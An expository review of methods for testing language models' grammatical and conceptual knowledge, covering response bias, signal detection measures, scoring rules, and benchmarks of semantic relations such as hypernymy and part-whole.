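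Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse yes/no experiments. It distinguishes between the ability to tell true statements from false ones and the tendency to say "yes". Applied to a language model, it assumes that the model has evidence of varying strength that each statement is true. This evidence is stronger on average for true statements than for false ones, but the two ranges overlap. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for true and false statements, measured in standard deviations. Moving the criterion changes how often the model says "yes" but does not change d′.

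Suppose a model says "yes" to 95% of true statements about parts and wholes and to 60% of false ones. Call these rates H, for hits, and F, for false alarms. The model is right about 95% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 67.5%. Its sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.645 − 0.253 ≈ 1.39

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and Φ does the reverse. Now suppose the same model sees a true and a false statement together and picks the one with stronger evidence. The averages still differ by d′, but the difference between two independent strengths has a standard deviation of √2. The predicted accuracy is therefore

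Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(0.98) ≈ 84%

So the model could score 67.5% on one test and 84% on the other with no change in what it knows. Bias explains about half of the difference. With the same sensitivity and a criterion midway between the averages, the model would score Φ(d′/2), or about 76%, on the yes/no test. The other 8 points arise because a forced choice lets the model compare two pieces of evidence. Hu and Levy found that most models did better when a prompt showed both sentences. Some of that improvement would have occurred even if the models had understood both prompts equally well.

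The calculation assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same variance for true and false statements. If the standard deviation for false statements were instead twice that for true ones, the same yes/no answers would predict a forced-choice accuracy of about 69%, and if it were half that for true ones, they would predict 91%. A single pair of "yes" rates is not enough to distinguish these cases. The calculation also assumes that the model has no preference for the first or second option and that the two pieces of evidence are independent. The sentences in a minimal pair share most of their words, so their evidence is probably correlated. Anything that makes both sentences seem more plausible cancels out in the comparison, so forced-choice accuracy may be higher than predicted.

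An experimenter with access to a model's probabilities can avoid most of these assumptions. They measure how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" for each statement, then compare every true statement with every false one and calculate the share of pairs in which the true statement scores higher. This share is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and a constant lean towards "yes" does not affect it.

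### Measured biases

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models scored only slightly better than chance, gave unstable answers and were biased towards "yes". Millière notes that they also did better on grammatical sentences than on ungrammatical ones, as one would expect from that bias.

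The yes bias depended on the instructions. In the original study, people pressed one of two keys, while the models wrote open-ended replies that the researchers classified. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, gave four models the same prompt as the people, with instructions to answer C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. The bias disappeared in three of the four models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the human participants on the original answer key.

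An older model, davinci3, lost its response bias but still scored near chance when prompted. When the researchers built a minimal pair for each sentence and compared probabilities, though, scores were at or near ceiling for everything except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People scored 47.1% on the centre-embedded sentences. So response bias cannot be the main reason for davinci3's low prompted score. Either the model could not do what the prompt required, or its prompted answers drew on different knowledge than its probabilities did.

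Newer models can have the opposite bias. Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested GPT-5.2 on 235 claims from articles on theoretical syntax and a false counterpart of each. One true claim is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an absolutive subject. The false version has "ergative" in place of "absolutive". GPT-5.2 rejected 48% of the true claims but accepted only 8% of the false ones. When the claims came in lists of ten, it accepted more of both. Applying the formula for d′ to the published rates separates bias from sensitivity:

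| Presentation | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 52.0% | 7.7% | 72.1% | 1.48 |
| Lists of ten | 68.5% | 19.1% | 74.7% | 1.36 |

Accuracy rose with lists, but sensitivity fell slightly. The list apparently made GPT-5.2 more likely to accept claims without making it better at telling true claims from false ones.

Showing each true claim beside its false counterpart raised accuracy further, to 80.9% with the true claim first and 78.3% with it second. This improvement is not evidence that the contrast brought out knowledge that the single claims had hidden. Under the equal-variance assumption, the answers to single claims already predict a forced-choice accuracy of about 85%, which is higher than the observed average of 79.6%. Catalán Gris and Gerdes also warn against comparing the two scores directly, since picking the better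 of two claims is easier than judging one alone.

They attribute the difference between true and false claims more to caution than to ignorance. That seems right, but caution accounts for only a small part of the errors overall. With the same sensitivity and no bias, GPT-5.2 would still have scored only about 77% on single claims. The prompt also told the model to act as a fact-checker, and many of the claims were obscure, so its tendency to reject claims may not extend to statements about birds and wings.

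A bias towards one answer can raise a model's score on an unbalanced test. One part of the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* has questions with the options yes, no and maybe, and "yes" is the right answer disproportionately often. Many models lean towards "yes" or "maybe", which improves their scores. Newer models have a weaker yes bias and score lower as a result. The accuracy of the model in the worked example would also depend on the balance of the test. It would be 89.5% if 90% of the statements were true, but 45.5% if only 10% were true.

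Reversing the meaning of the replies causes a different problem. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had four models judge whether proposed answers to maths, science and trivia questions were correct. They then reversed what the replies meant, for example by negating the question or telling the models to say "No" for correct and "Yes" for incorrect. Across four such changes, the AUROC of the models' answers fell by an average of 0.127, and it was only 0.617 when "No" meant correct. A constant lean towards "yes" would not lower the AUROC, so the models must have had trouble expressing their judgments under the new rules. A predictor that read their internal states could still recover the judgments fairly well.

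Forced choice has its own bias, towards an option's label or position. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) presented pairs of sentences as A and B in random order, so the right answer was A about half the time. On English pairs, the base version of Mixtral chose A 70% of the time. On Chinese pairs, the tuned version of Llama 3 chose A 73% of the time and the base version of Qwen2 chose it 36% of the time.

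### Correcting for bias

The simplest precaution is to use equal numbers of true and false statements, so that a model that always says "yes" scores 50%. Making the false statements out of the true ones, for instance by swapping "wing" and "bird", also helps, because both sets then contain the same words. Balance prevents a bias from inflating the score, but the bias can still hide some of what the model knows, as with the model in the worked example, which would still score 67.5%.

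To recover it, an experimenter can compare the two answers within each pair:

log P(yes | true) − log P(no | true) > log P(yes | false) − log P(no | false)

If a model is biased towards "yes" by the same amount on every question, the "yes" scores for both statements rise equally and the comparison does not change. This scoring turns a yes/no test into a kind of forced choice, although the model receives the two statements separately.

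For ordinary forced choice, the remedy is to ask twice with the options swapped. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, average the preference for the right sentence over both orders:

½ [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]

The right sentence is option 1 in prompt p₁ and option 2 in prompt p₂. Suppose the model favours the right sentence by 0.5 based on content, but also favours option 1 by 2 regardless of content. Its total preference for the right sentence is 2.5 in p₁ and −1.5 in p₂, so it answers only p₁ correctly. The average preference is 0.5, which counts as a pass. Scoring each order separately would give half credit, and requiring both answers to be right would give none.

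The best rule depends on the purpose. Averaging gives a better idea of what the model has learned. But users normally ask in only one order, so the separate answers better predict how often the model will be wrong in practice.

Averaging removes a bias completely only if the bias is constant, which it may not be. GPT-5.2 did slightly better when the true claim came first, which suggests a small preference for the first option. But when given two unrelated true claims, it chose the second 61% of the time.

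### Nine methods on the same sentences

Hu and Levy had tried fairly basic prompts and ways of scoring them. Ide and colleagues compared nine methods on BLiMP and on CLiMP, a similar benchmark for Chinese. They used eight models, six for each language.

Three methods use only the sentence's own probability. They compare totals, averages per token (a word or piece of a word), and totals with a milder correction for length. For a sentence s of n tokens, the milder correction is

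log P(s) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8

Three more methods apply the same formulas after placing the sentence in a template that begins by saying the following sentence is grammatically acceptable. The seventh puts both sentences in a template that calls the first acceptable and the second not, then checks which order is more probable. The eighth is a forced choice between A and B. The ninth asks a yes/no question about each sentence and picks the one with the higher probability of "yes" relative to "no". This gives the same result as the correction for yes bias described above.

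These are the average accuracies on BLiMP for four of the methods:

| Model | Sentence probability | Probability in a template | A/B choice | Yes/no, compared within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 79.6% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 77.1% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral, base | 82.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral, tuned | 82.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
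| Qwen2, base | 80.4% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2, tuned | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

The yes/no method did best for five of the six models, which is surprising because yes/no questions had done poorly in earlier studies. A difference in scoring probably explains part of this. Hu and Levy scored the answer to each sentence separately, whereas here a model could say "yes" to both sentences in a pair and still pass. The A/B method did not correct for a similar bias. Each pair appeared in only one random order, so a preference for A or B lowered the models' accuracy somewhat.

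The advantage did not carry over to Chinese. On CLiMP, probability in a template was the most accurate method for all six models, and the yes/no method was up to 9 points behind. In English, for most models, the yes/no method did better on subject-verb agreement, and the template did better on quantifiers such as "fewer than" and "at most". A majority vote over five predictions from the two methods worked better than either method alone in nearly all cases. The best combination reached 90.2% on BLiMP, compared with 88.6% for people.

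Whichever method was used, models did worse on BLiMP pairs in which the bad sentence contains the same words as the good one in a different order. Average accuracy was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the rest. People also found them harder, but the gap was smaller (83.1% and 89.7%). Ide and colleagues suspect that models are not sensitive enough to word order. That would be a serious problem for tests of relations, since "The wing is part of the bird" and "The bird is part of the wing" differ only in word order. However, the reordered BLiMP pairs test complicated syntax, such as moving a question word out of a phrase, and may be difficult for that reason instead.

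### Larger models and unusual text

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 grammatical minimal pairs, comparing probabilities with eight prompts. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when measured by probability, and larger ones did better when prompted. Hu and Frank had found that the gap between the two methods shrank as models grew, and in this study it reversed.

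Task demands can explain why a gap shrinks, but not why prompting would outperform reading probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) offers an explanation based on how unusual the test sentences are. The study concerns focus, the emphasis that speakers mark with stress and writers with capitals or italics. Both "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" are acceptable on their own, but in reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" the first is natural and the second is odd.

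Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, covering six uses of focus, and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. All were instruction-tuned. There were three scoring rules. For sentence probability, a model passes if

log P(good | C) > log P(bad | C)

where C is the context. For forced choice, it passes if

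log P("A" | C_A) + log P("B" | C_B) > log P("A" | C_B) + log P("B" | C_A)

where the good sentence is option A in prompt C_A and option B in prompt C_B. For yes/no questions, it passes if

log P("Yes" | C_good) + log P("No" | C_bad) > log P("Yes" | C_bad) + log P("No" | C_good)

where C_good and C_bad are the prompts about the good and the bad sentence. A constant preference for "A" or "Yes" adds the same amount to both sides of the last two rules, so it has no effect.

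Every model scored above chance on sentence probability, and the smaller ones did better on this measure than on prompts. Some larger models did clearly better on forced choice. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 95.3% with one prompt and 91.7% with the other, beating its own sentence probabilities on all six uses of focus. Two other Gemma 4 models beat their probabilities with only one of the two prompts, so the wording still mattered. Song and colleagues found that prompting overtook probabilities at 70 billion parameters, and all these models are well below that size. The point at which prompting overtakes probabilities evidently depends on the models and the material as well as size.

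To check whether the models were using the context, Pasternak ran every item without it. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, probably because some words, such as "vicar", are more natural to emphasise than others, such as "the". But scores were much higher with the context, so this shortcut explains little of the result.

The proposed explanation is that models rarely produce emphasis unless the earlier text contains some. Both sentences are therefore improbable as output, which makes the difference between their probabilities less reliable. In a forced choice, the model only has to read the emphasis. If this is right, more unusual emphasis markers should worsen results more on sentence probability tests than on forced-choice tests.

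The second experiment tested this prediction with ten invented markers. Each was a random string of three to five symbols, such as @;#, placed before the emphasised word and mirrored after it. Accuracy generally fell, but sentence probability still beat chance for every model. Forced-choice accuracy fell less, even after Pasternak accounted for the different starting scores. A forced-choice prompt significantly beat sentence probability in twelve cases, up from five. These results support the explanation, though only for one linguistic phenomenon.

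Yes/no questions did worst, with scores around chance in the second experiment. A constant bias toward yes can't explain this, because the scoring cancels it. Pasternak suggests that showing the model both sentences makes clear what it should judge, but adds that better prompts might have helped. This suggestion fits with how well the yes/no method of Ide and colleagues did in English. An ungrammatical sentence is wrong by itself, while badly placed emphasis is wrong only in comparison with a better placement. "The bird is part of the wing" is also wrong by itself, so yes/no questions may work better for relations than for focus.

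### What prompted answers draw on

Even when prompting a model and reading its probabilities give similar accuracy, the two methods often give different results on particular items. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25 between them, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right on 85% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 75% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to about 81%.

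The study also tested whether models introspect, that is, whether their prompted answers draw on their own sentence probabilities. If they do, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But this could also happen because a model is more similar to itself than to any other, so a fair test has to compare it with a nearly identical model. The researchers used versions of OLMo 2 trained on the same data in different orders.

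They found that a model's prompted preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. On the 294 pairs that divided the models most, the correlation between prompted preferences and probabilities was about 0.14 across different OLMo models. Within a single model it was about 0.01 lower, which is no real difference. The result was the same for predicting the next word, even in random strings of words, where no right answer could make the methods agree. One of the grammar prompts directly asked the model which sentence it was more likely to produce as a language model.

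*Looking Inward* (2024) reports evidence of introspection in models that had received extra training in predicting their own behaviour. These models predicted their own replies better than other models trained on the same facts. However, they failed to predict some properties of long replies, and they had no advantage in predicting whether hints would sway their answers. Song and colleagues point out that the study did not control for how similar the models were. They also acknowledge that their own negative result might not hold in other settings, such as larger closed models.

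If prompted answers do not draw on a model's sentence probabilities, they may reflect separate, factual knowledge. A model might know rules of grammar the way it knows a bread recipe, from having read about them. Good prompted answers would then reveal little about the knowledge of language that the model uses when it writes. The findings on size are compatible with this, since larger models also tend to know more facts. Probabilities may also be the better measure of grammar. For the sentences from the yes-bias dispute, Hu and colleagues found that differences in probability between the sentences in each pair closely tracked how many people accepted each sentence, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

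As an alternative, Pasternak proposes that probabilities test something like production and prompts test something like comprehension. A language model has to interpret the text it receives as well as continue it, and the two tasks may draw on different knowledge. If so, prompted answers would reveal an equally important part of what the model has learned about language, even if the model isn't introspecting.

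The invented markers count against a simple version of the factual view, because no model could have read about them. But the experiment does not rule the view out, since a model could guess that the symbols mark emphasis and then apply a rule it had read about. Unlike reading probabilities, prompting asks for an explicit judgment and also puts the sentence in the input. Separating the effects of these two differences would take a test in which the model has to use the sentence's meaning without judging the sentence. Pasternak suggests tasks such as writing code.

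The dispute matters less for concepts than for grammar. People can speak a language well even if they can't state its rules, so a test of stated rules may miss what they know. But someone who said "the wing is part of the bird" and could not answer which was part of which would seem not to understand the relation. A test of relations should in large part measure the facts a model can state, whether or not those facts also affect the probabilities it assigns to sentences.

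## Tests that ask which relation holds between two concepts

A relation test either names a relation and asks whether it holds between two concepts, or gives two concepts and asks for the relation. Scores depend heavily on which false pairs the designer includes, whether the test allows the answer "no relation", and whether it requires the right answer in both directions.

### Sentence verification

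Psychologists tested people this way long before language models existed. In a sentence-verification experiment, a person reads a statement such as "A robin is a bird" and says whether it is true. Experiments published in 1973 by Rips, Shoben and Smith, and separately by Rosch, found that people respond faster when the example is typical of its category, so "A robin is a bird" takes less time than "A penguin is a bird".

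Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, adapted the experiment to language models by replacing speed with probability. They took 565 examples from ten categories, which 209 people had rated for typicality in the 1970s, and measured quantities such as

log P(bird | A robin is a)

In models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, these values had correlations of between 0.24 and 0.41 with the human ratings. A model that only counted sequences of up to five words had the weakest correlation, but it was only slightly weaker than those of several of the smaller neural networks. Much of the agreement may therefore come from common phrases.

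All 565 statements were true, so the experiment measured how strongly models associate an example with its category, not whether they would reject "A robin is a fish". Misra and colleagues also note that models of the time were largely insensitive to negation, which makes a high probability for "bird" after "A robin is a" weak evidence that a model has verified anything.

Other early tests, several of which Cao and colleagues review, looked at which word a model predicted first. Ettinger gave BERT sentences like "A robin is a …" and found that its first choice was right for about 40% of 18 words. Ravichander and colleagues used 576 words, and BERT's accuracy fell from 68% to 44% when they made the words plural. BERT's answers also depended on the article before the blank. It completed "A hammer is a …" with words such as "tool" and "weapon", but "A hammer is an …" with "object" and "instrument".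 A test designer who writes "A moth is an …" because the expected answer is "insect" therefore gives the model part of the answer.

### Choosing true and false pairs

A test that supplies both concepts avoids this problem, but its designer needs a source of pairs, usually an existing database. *Navigating Semantic Relations* (2025), for example, draws 100 pairs for each relation from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. Its prompts define every relation, so the test doesn't require knowledge of the technical names.

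Databases can be unreliable as answer keys because people compiled them for other purposes. The thesaurus of the IEEE, an engineering association, lists "4G mobile communication" as an alternative label for "5G mobile communication". Aggarwal, Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Research Topic Ontologies*, wanted pairs of topics with the same meaning, so they had three experts check the labels by hand. In a similar list of physics topics, the experts accepted only 125 of 608 alternative labels.

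False pairs need even more care, since they determine which shortcuts work. These are some possible foils for "A feather is part of a bird":

| False statement | Type of foil | Shortcut that would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| A feather is part of a teapot | Random | "Feather" and "teapot" rarely appear together |
| A feather is part of a fish | Sibling of the right category | "Feather" appears less often with "fish" than with "bird" |
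| A nest is part of a bird | Associated, but not a part | Texts seldom call a nest a part of anything |
| A bird is part of a feather | Reversed | Texts seldom call a bird a part of anything |

No single type rules out every shortcut, so a good test mixes them and gives a separate score for each.

Random foils can make a weak system look strong. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) evaluates a system that proposed 429 links between concepts, of which experts accepted 344 and rejected 85. To compare the system with simpler methods, the study adds 500 random pairs from different domains. It counts the system as accepting all of its own proposals and rejecting all the random pairs. This gives the system 91% accuracy, even though it was wrong about all 85 pairs the experts rejected.

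*CO-NNECT* (2021) uses harder foils to train and test a classifier that can answer "no relation". Half of the foils are true pairs in reverse order. The other half replace one concept with another from the same relation, so that feather–bird and handle–door might produce feather–door. These replacements stop the classifier from succeeding just by learning which words tend to name parts. The reversed pairs are a problem because a bird and a feather are still related when the order changes. If "has part" is among the options, it is a better answer for bird–feather than "no relation", but it would be marked wrong. Reversing a pair of opposites produces another true pair.

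The more closely an option meant to be wrong resembles the right answer, the more likely it is to be true. In *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a reasoner, a program that works out what a set of definitions logically implies. Under one of their definitions, from materials science, a grain boundary has exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment. They create candidate wrong options by replacing "crystal" with a sibling, broader, narrower or incompatible category, or by changing "exactly two" to "exactly three" or "some". The reasoner then removes options that are equivalent to the right answer, along with more specific ones that also follow from the database.

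Many of the remaining options are not false, though. Anything with exactly two crystal members also has some crystal member, so the option with "some" is true but less precise. Other options are unproven, because the database neither implies them nor rules them out. Only options that contradict a definition are certain to be false if the database is right. These made up 43.5% of the options counted as wrong in a small database about pizza, but 1.2% in the materials-science database and 1.9% in one about diseases. Six models scored between 41.1% and 76.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The correct answer is the option that best describes something, so some of the models' errors were probably true statements that were too vague to count as correct.

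### Ambiguous words

Ambiguity can also make a supposedly false pair true. Ravichander and colleagues removed ambiguous words, which limits a test to an unusual part of the vocabulary. Hanna and Mareček kept them and put an example sentence before each question to show which sense was meant, but BERT's accuracy fell by about 5 points. Their scoring also counted only the model's first choice. "Orange" appeared once with "fruit" as the right answer and once with "colour", so a model that knew both answers could get only half the credit.

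In their human comparison, Cao and colleagues accepted answers that fit any sense of a word and excluded answers that fit more than one relation. Using glosses instead of words deals with ambiguity more directly, but it adds an auxiliary demand, because the model has to identify each concept from a short definition before it can say how the two are related.

### The gloss-pair test

The test that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026 has this drawback. Its 3,069 pairs of word senses come from WordNet, a database that links senses by relation, and from WordNet's counterparts in other languages. Of these, 2,332 pair a category with a broader one, 659 pair a part with its whole, and 78 are opposites. Every sense has a gloss in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese. The test uses all 25 ordered combinations of languages, so one gloss may be in Greek and the other in Japanese.

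The researchers removed senses whose gloss contains the word it defines. The two words in a pair therefore never appear together in a question, and a model can't rely directly on how often they occur together in text. But definitions often name a broader category, so a gloss for "robin" could contain the word "bird", which would hint at both the relation and its direction.

The model must say how sense B is related to sense A by replying with one digit, which stands for hypernym (broader category), hyponym (narrower category), antonym (opposite), holonym (whole) or meronym (part). It then gets the same question with the glosses swapped. If the two replies are inverses, such as "hypernym" in one order and "hyponym" in the other, the pair receives the label from the original order. Otherwise the pair counts as unmatched, which is always a wrong answer.

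The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For antonyms, precision is the share of pairs labelled "antonym" that are antonyms, and recall is the share of antonym pairs that receive the label. A model that labels every pair "antonym" has high recall but low precision, and so a low F1. The overall score is the average F1 for the three relations, so the 78 antonym pairs together count as much as the 2,332 hypernymy pairs.

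Cao and colleagues tested 17 models, 15 of them open models with about 3 to 122 billion parameters. These are some of the results without worked examples:

| Model or baseline | Antonymy | Hypernymy | Holonymy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
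| Trained classifier | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Random baseline | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The random baseline picks each label with a probability based on how common that relation is in the data. Only eight models did significantly better than this baseline, and only one did significantly better than the trained classifier. Giving the models five worked examples helped some but hurt others, including GPT-5.6 Luna, whose average fell to 0.33.

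The classifier is a small neural network that takes numerical representations of the two glosses as input. Its score shows that the glosses contain useful information about the relations. But the classifier was trained on other pairs from the same dataset, so it could learn the dataset's labeling conventions, while the language models were given at most five examples.

The models did worst on parts and wholes. GPT-5.6 Luna answered "holonym" less than 1% of the time and "meronym" about 2% of the time, although each is the right answer to about 11% of the questions. When models labelled these pairs consistently but wrongly, they chose "hypernym" 59% of the time. They apparently identified which concept included the other but treated the whole as a broader category.

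Unfamiliar terminology is one possible explanation, since people rarely use the word "holonym". Replacing the technical terms with plain descriptions did not significantly change accuracy (43.7% with the descriptions, 43.4% without), but the comparison used only one model, and overall accuracy mostly reflects hypernymy. Plain wording might still help other models with parts and wholes.

### Three scores from the same answers

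For hypernymy pairs without worked examples, the models gave the right answer in both orders 22% of the time on average, and in only one order 39% of the time. These results can produce three different scores:

- A model could get credit for a pair if it is right at least once: 22% + 39% = 61%.
- Each question could count separately, so that one right answer earns half the credit: 22% + 39%/2 = 41.5%.
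- A model could get credit only if it is right in both orders: 22%.

For comparison, the random baseline answers "hypernym" and "hyponym" 38% of the time each, so it has a 38% chance of getting each hypernymy question right. It has a 14% chance (0.38²) of getting both questions in a pair right and a 62% chance (1 − 0.62²) of getting at least one right.

| Scoring rule | Average of 17 models | Random baseline | Always "hypernym" |
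|---|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 61% | 62% | 100% |
| Each question separately | 41.5% | 38% | 50% |
| Right in both orders | 22% | 14% | 0% |

The highest of the three scores is no better than the random baseline, and a model that always answers "hypernym" would get a perfect score under the same rule. Requiring both answers to be right prevents this and makes the models' advantage over the baseline clearer. However, the random baseline is fairly high because it uses the proportions of the relations in the data. Choosing among the five labels with equal probability would give 36%, 20% and 4%.

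As with forced choice, scoring each question separately better predicts how often a user who asks once will get a right answer. But to support a claim that a model knows the direction of a relation, a test must give credit only when both answers in a pair are right.

Consistency under reversal can also be misleading. A model that always answers "antonym" is perfectly consistent, because antonymy is symmetric. EuroMoE, a small European model, gave this answer 93% of the time. This kind of bias helps explain why the models were right in both orders for 50% of antonym pairs on average, compared with 22% for hypernymy. F1 corrects for this bias, and EuroMoE's F1 for antonymy was only 0.05.

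An inconsistent pair of answers is also hard to interpret. When models were right about a hypernymy pair in only one order, they gave the same label in both orders 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models have limited knowledge of direction, and cite separate evidence that models' internal states encode direction only weakly. A preference for one label would also produce this pattern. EuroLLM 22B, for instance, answered "hyponym" 83% of the time. Like a bias towards "yes", such a preference could hide some of what the model knows.

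An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities could check this. If B is the broader category, the model passes when

log P(hypernym | A, B) − log P(hyponym | A, B) > log P(hypernym | B, A) − log P(hyponym | B, A)

A constant preference for either label cancels out, as in the correction for yes bias. If a model passed this test but gave inconsistent answers, it would have some information about direction that did not show in its replies.

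The one-digit format also lowered some scores. When models were given no worked examples, about 14% of replies on average were not valid digits, and these counted as wrong. Most of the invalid replies came from a few models. Gemma 4 12B gave a valid digit only 19% of the time and Marco-Nano almost never did, so their scores are weak evidence of what they know.

The researchers did not let any of the 17 models reason before answering, because some have no reasoning mode and they wanted to compare all the models on equal terms. The results therefore apply only to immediate answers. Reasoning helped in the similar task that Aggarwal and colleagues used. Their prompt had a model define two research topics, write a sentence containing both and think about how they might be related before choosing a label. The model then did the same with the topics reversed, and fixed rules settled any disagreement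 between the two answers. This raised the best F1 from 0.677 to 0.730.

The researchers did not give the gloss-pair test to people, so how hard people would find it is unclear. The antonymy scores are less certain than the others because there were so few antonym pairs. WordNet is public, so models may have seen the glosses during training, which would inflate their scores.

### Comparing models with people

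In the earlier study, Cao and colleagues did test people. They had 48 people and six models supply the missing words in sentences such as "A wall is a part of a …". People could type up to five words, and the researchers combined the replies of four people into one list, ranked by how often each word appeared. For the models, they ranked words by probability. The models were two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3, so the results may not apply to newer models.

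The study measured symmetry by checking whether each word in a pair produced the other. If "day" produced "night" among the first five words, and "night" also produced "day", the pair scored 1; otherwise it scored 0.

| Relation | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Synonymy | 0.65 | 0.34 |

These scores don't isolate knowledge of symmetry, because they also depend on producing the expected word. Suppose a model produces the expected word 80% of the time in each direction, independently. It would score 0.8², or 0.64, even if it never treated the relation as one-way.

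A separate measure tested whether people and models could tell relations apart. In reply to "A wall is a part of a …", "building" and "house" should rank above words with a different relation to "wall", such as "arch" and "partition". For each pair of right and wrong relations, the researchers compared the average ranks of the two groups of words. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 0 means the right words ranked no higher than the wrong ones.

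The six relations gave 30 such combinations, and the scores added up to 21.3 for people and between 7.5 and 12.3 for the models. Cao and colleagues describe these totals as the number of combinations distinguished on average. Dividing them by 30 gives average scores of 0.71 for people and 0.25 to 0.41 for the models, which makes it clearer that even people often mixed words from different relations.

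The gap is large, but the comparison somewhat favours people, because each human list combined the answers of four people. The answer key was also incomplete. For example, it did not include that a professor is part of a university, although both the people and all six models gave this answer.

Antonymy was the easiest relation for models here and in the gloss-pair test, possibly for different reasons. Opposites often occur together in text, which helps a model supply a missing word. Glosses remove most of that advantage. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models instead detect that two definitions are similar but contrasting. If they don't detect the additional features of a category or a part, they may choose "antonym" as the closest of the five labels. This would also explain why they often gave that label to hypernymy pairs.

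### Recognising that two concepts are unrelated

Every pair in the gloss-pair test has one of the listed relations, so the test can't show whether a model would invent a relation between unrelated concepts. A benchmark from February 2026 tries to measure this with analogies. It has 103 questions based on real relations, such as "Artist is to brush as carpenter is to …", and 100 based on supposedly unrelated pairs. One of these is "Chess is to math as paper is to …", with the options glass, plastic, broccoli and cloth. The expected answer is broccoli, because it has nothing to do with paper.

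More than 1,000 people in India took the test and scored 95.1% on the unrelated pairs. The 29 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored at most 41.35% on these pairs but at least 86.5% on the related pairs. Guessing would give 25%.

This is weak evidence that models can't recognise unrelated concepts. None of the options is "no relation", and the models' prompt doesn't mention that possibility. A model has to decide that the first pair is unrelated and then infer that it should choose an unrelated word for the second pair too. It might know that paper has nothing to do with broccoli and still pick cloth, since analogy questions normally ask for a related word. It also isn't obvious that chess and maths are unrelated. People's high score shows that the expected answers aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't separate knowledge of the concepts from understanding of this unusual task.

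The same project has a larger set of 225,000 questions from 74 disciplines, and accuracy on it was only about 2%. A model that knew nothing about the subjects could still get 25% by guessing, so difficult subject matter can't explain the low score. One possible explanation is that most of the questions used unrelated pairs and the models kept choosing related words. Another is a systematic error in the answer key or the scoring. The published account doesn't give the proportion of unrelated pairs in the large set or identify the models tested, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about their knowledge of the 74 disciplines.

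The published error rates are also inconsistent. Models reportedly mistook an average of 37.6% of unrelated pairs for related ones. Yet every model got at least 58.65% of the questions about unrelated pairs wrong, and under the benchmark's definition, every wrong answer to those questions is this kind of mistake. The 37.6% would make sense as a share of all 203 questions, but then average accuracy on unrelated pairs would be about 24%, close to guessing.

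Aggarwal and colleagues' dataset has 8,075 pairs of research topics from engineering, physics and biomedicine, with the labels "broader", "narrower", "same-as" and "other". They included "other" for unconnected topics, so that a model would not have to choose a relation when none applied. They then fine-tuned 12 open models by training them further on examples from the dataset.

| Label | Average F1 after fine-tuning |
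|---|---|
| Other | 0.943 |
| Broader | 0.904 |
| Narrower | 0.893 |
| Same-as | 0.885 |

"Other" was the easiest label. The best model, Gemma 2 27B, identified 396 of the 410 unconnected pairs in the test, so language models can learn to recognise unconnected topics when they have a label for them and examples of its use. How well they do this without training is less clear, because the study gives no separate score for "other" in that case. About half of the unconnected pairs were random combinations of topics, which are easy to reject, so the results might be worse for closely associated topics that have none of the three relations.

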